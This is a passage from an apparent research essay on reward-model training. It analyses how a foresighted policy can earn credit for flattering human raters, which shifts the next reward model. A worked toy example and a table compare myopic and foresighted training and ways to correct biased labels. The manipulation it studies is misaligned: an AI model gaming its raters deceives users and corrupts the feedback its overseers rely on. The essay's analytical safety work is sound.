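The effect on individual answers is easiest to see with a reward model trained on squared error. The exact correction for an answer is then

$$\big\langle\bar g,\mathcal I(x,y)\big\rangle=k\,(m-r)=\underbrace{k\,(U-r)}_{\text{correction}}+\underbrace{k\,b}_{\text{credit for bias}},\qquad k=\bar g^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\phi r.$$

The number $k$ measures how much the policy's average score rises when retraining raises this answer's score. It should usually be positive for answers like those the policy already gives. When $k$ is positive, the first part is the correction that Gauthier and colleagues intend, and the second part rewards the policy for answers that the raters overrate.

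Suppose an answer deserves 5 and the reward model gives it 6, but flattery leads the rater to give it 8. With $k=1$, an honest label would produce a deduction of 1. The flattered label is 3 points higher, so the answer gets a bonus of 2 instead. The foresighted policy treats the overrated answer as if it were underrated, because the next reward model will score it higher.

The relaxed form of the correction avoids this by using true quality $U$ where the exact form uses the label. In the example, it correctly produces a deduction. But developers who knew $U$ for every answer wouldn't have to worry about swayed raters. Gauthier and colleagues could use $U$ only because their experiments fixed the standard of quality in advance. A developer who used raters' marks in place of $U$ would bring back the bonus for flattery.

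The lookahead correction still depends on the raters, because it estimates the error from changes in the reward model, and their labels produce those changes. If the latest labels favoured flattery, the scores for flattering answers have probably just risen, and the correction gives those answers a bonus. The effect could be large, since the correction changed which answer the algorithm chose in 224 of the experiment's 500 steps.

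Myopic training can stop at a point where the steering term is far from zero, so Gauthier and colleagues also suggest monitoring this term to detect collapse. Developers might be able to do this without knowing the true quality of any answer. But a large steering term shows only that the policy could raise its score by changing the next reward model. The term may point towards better answers, more flattery, or a mix of both.

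### A worked example

A made-up example shows how the same term can help or harm. Let $y$ be the amount of detail in an answer, with true value $4y-y^2$, which peaks at 4 when $y=2$. The reward model gives the answer a score of $wy$, and the developers refit $w$ after every small change so that the score is exact for the current answer. With honest labels, $w=4-y$. The policy also receives a penalty of $0.1y^2$ for moving away from its reference.

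A myopic update holds $w$ fixed, so it sees a slope of

$$w-0.2y=4-1.2y.$$

The policy keeps adding detail until $y=3.33$, where the true value is only 2.22. At that point $w$ is 0.67, so the reward model still gives higher scores for more detail, although more detail would make the answer worse.

With honest labels, foresight corrects the error. A foresighted update also includes the effect of the fall in $w$. Each extra unit of detail lowers $w$ by 1, which lowers the score by $y$, so the steering term is $-y$. The full slope is $4-2.2y$, and the policy stops at $y=1.82$, where the value is 3.97. Without the penalty, the policy would stop at $y=2$.

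Now let the policy add an amount of flattery $z \ge 0$, starting at zero. Flattery raises the rater's mark by $z$ but lowers the true value to the user by $0.5z$, and the policy also incurs a penalty of $0.1z^2$. The mark is now $4y-y^2+z$, and the true value is $4y-y^2-0.5z$.

| Reward model | Training | Detail | Flattery | Rater's mark | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see flattery | Ignores the influence | 3.33 | 0 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
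| Cannot see flattery | Counts all of it | 1.82 | 5 | 8.97 | 1.47 |
| Sees flattery and scores it at weight 1 | Ignores the influence | 3.33 | 5 | 7.22 | −0.28 |
| Sees flattery and scores it at weight 1 | Counts all of it | 1.82 | 5 | 8.97 | 1.47 |
| Trained on honest labels | Counts only the effect of its data | 1.82 | 0 | 3.97 | 3.97 |

In the first two rows, the score is $wy$, which does not include flattery. With $w$ fixed, flattery brings only a penalty, so the myopic policy never flatters. The foresighted policy accounts for the next refit, where a flattered rater's higher marks raise $w$. Each unit of flattery adds $1/y$ to $w$, and so adds 1 to the score. The policy therefore flatters until the marginal penalty, $0.2z$, also reaches 1, at $z=5$. It gets the detail nearly right, but the user loses 2.5 to flattery. The reward model also becomes less accurate because the refit attributes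 marks earned by flattery to detail. This leaves $w$ at 4.93 instead of the 2.18 that honest labels would give.

In the next two rows, the reward model has learned from earlier labels that raters like flattery, and the score is $wy+z$. Flattery now raises the score immediately, so even the myopic policy increases it to 5. The myopic policy also still gives too much detail, and the user is worse off than with a blank answer. The foresighted policy flatters just as much but gives the right amount of detail.

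Ignoring the influence therefore protects the user only when the present reward model does not reward the manipulation. A reward model that scores the whole answer can probably detect most flattery, so ordinary sycophancy seems closer to the second case. Slow changes in the raters, such as lower standards next month, are closer to the first case, because the text of today's answer may not reveal them.

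In the first case, foresight would be better than ignoring the influence if each unit of flattery harmed the user by less than about 0.35. It would also be better if the policy's penalty for flattery were doubled, because that would halve the flattery and raise the foresighted policy's value to 2.72. Limiting the influence itself can therefore make foresight safer.

Gauthier and colleagues' coefficient $\gamma$ is less precise because it scales the whole correction, so lowering it weakens the useful correction along with the incentive to flatter. Halving the steering term in the first case gives $y=2.63$ and $z=2.5$, for a value of 2.35, which is slightly better than ignoring the influence.

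### Counting the data but not the effect on raters

The table's last row combines two of the approaches. The policy gets credit for how its choice of answers changes the reward model's training data, but not for changing the people who label that data. Full foresight uses the reward model that would result if raters marked the answers in whatever state $h$ (mood, beliefs and standards) those answers put them in. The combined method instead assumes that raters mark the same answers in a baseline state $\bar h$. If raters in that state are honest, the correction $k(U-r)$ remains and the credit for bias disappears.

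Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives could express this by treating the rater's state as the delicate variable and the training data and reward model as ordinary ones. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues test the combination.

Removing the credit from the steering term is enough only if the labels that train the reward model are also honest. When the reward model already gives flattery a weight of 1, the ordinary policy gradient also reinforces flattery, so the policy still flatters and the value remains 1.47.

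Honest labels are difficult to obtain because nobody observes the mark a rater would have given without being flattered. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl on when experiments can separate the effects of different causal paths. Experiments generally can't do this if the same variable passes the influence along both a path that should count and one that shouldn't. The rater's reading of the answer looks like such a variable, because it both informs and flatters them.

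The designers could try to estimate the missing mark. A rough estimate of the rater's baseline state is enough, even if it doesn't depend on the policy's action. But the mark has to depend on the answer, or it would carry no information about quality. The designers would therefore need another reward model to predict how an unswayed rater would mark any given answer, and that model would need its own honest labels.

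Other people could provide some of those labels, since a reviewer may not be moved by flattery written for someone else. But the reviewer may know less about what the user needed, and a made-up test report could fool both the reviewer and the user. Comparing answers, like decoupled feedback, cancels the effect of a good mood that raises every mark equally, but not the effect of flattery in the worked example, which raises only the mark of the answer that contains it. Uesato and colleagues also note that no algorithm could fix the problem if tampering replaced every mark with the same number, because the marks would then contain no information.

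Developers can measure some kinds of influence directly. Hardt and colleagues note that the effect of any one action gives a lower bound on a firm's power, even if an investigator doesn't know what the firm is optimising. A developer could likewise add flattery to randomly chosen answers and measure how much the raters' marks rise. The increase would be a lower bound on how far the policy could sway its raters, and the developer could use it to correct the labels for that kind of flattery. The experiment would miss any kind of persuasion the developer hadn't thought to test.

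The designers also have to decide which changes in a rater to exclude. Excluding every effect on beliefs would remove the benefit of good explanations along with the harm of deception.

Imperfect labels may still be good enough. Suppose outside reviewers reduce the effect of flattery on the mark from 1 to $s$ per unit. If the reward model can't detect flattery, the fully foresighted policy then flatters by $5s$ and reaches a true value of $3.97-2.5s$. This is better than ignoring the influence when $s$ is below about 0.7, so the reviewers would need to remove only about 30% of the effect. The threshold depends on the example's numbers, and a real developer would have to estimate both the bias remaining in the labels and the harm done by myopic training.
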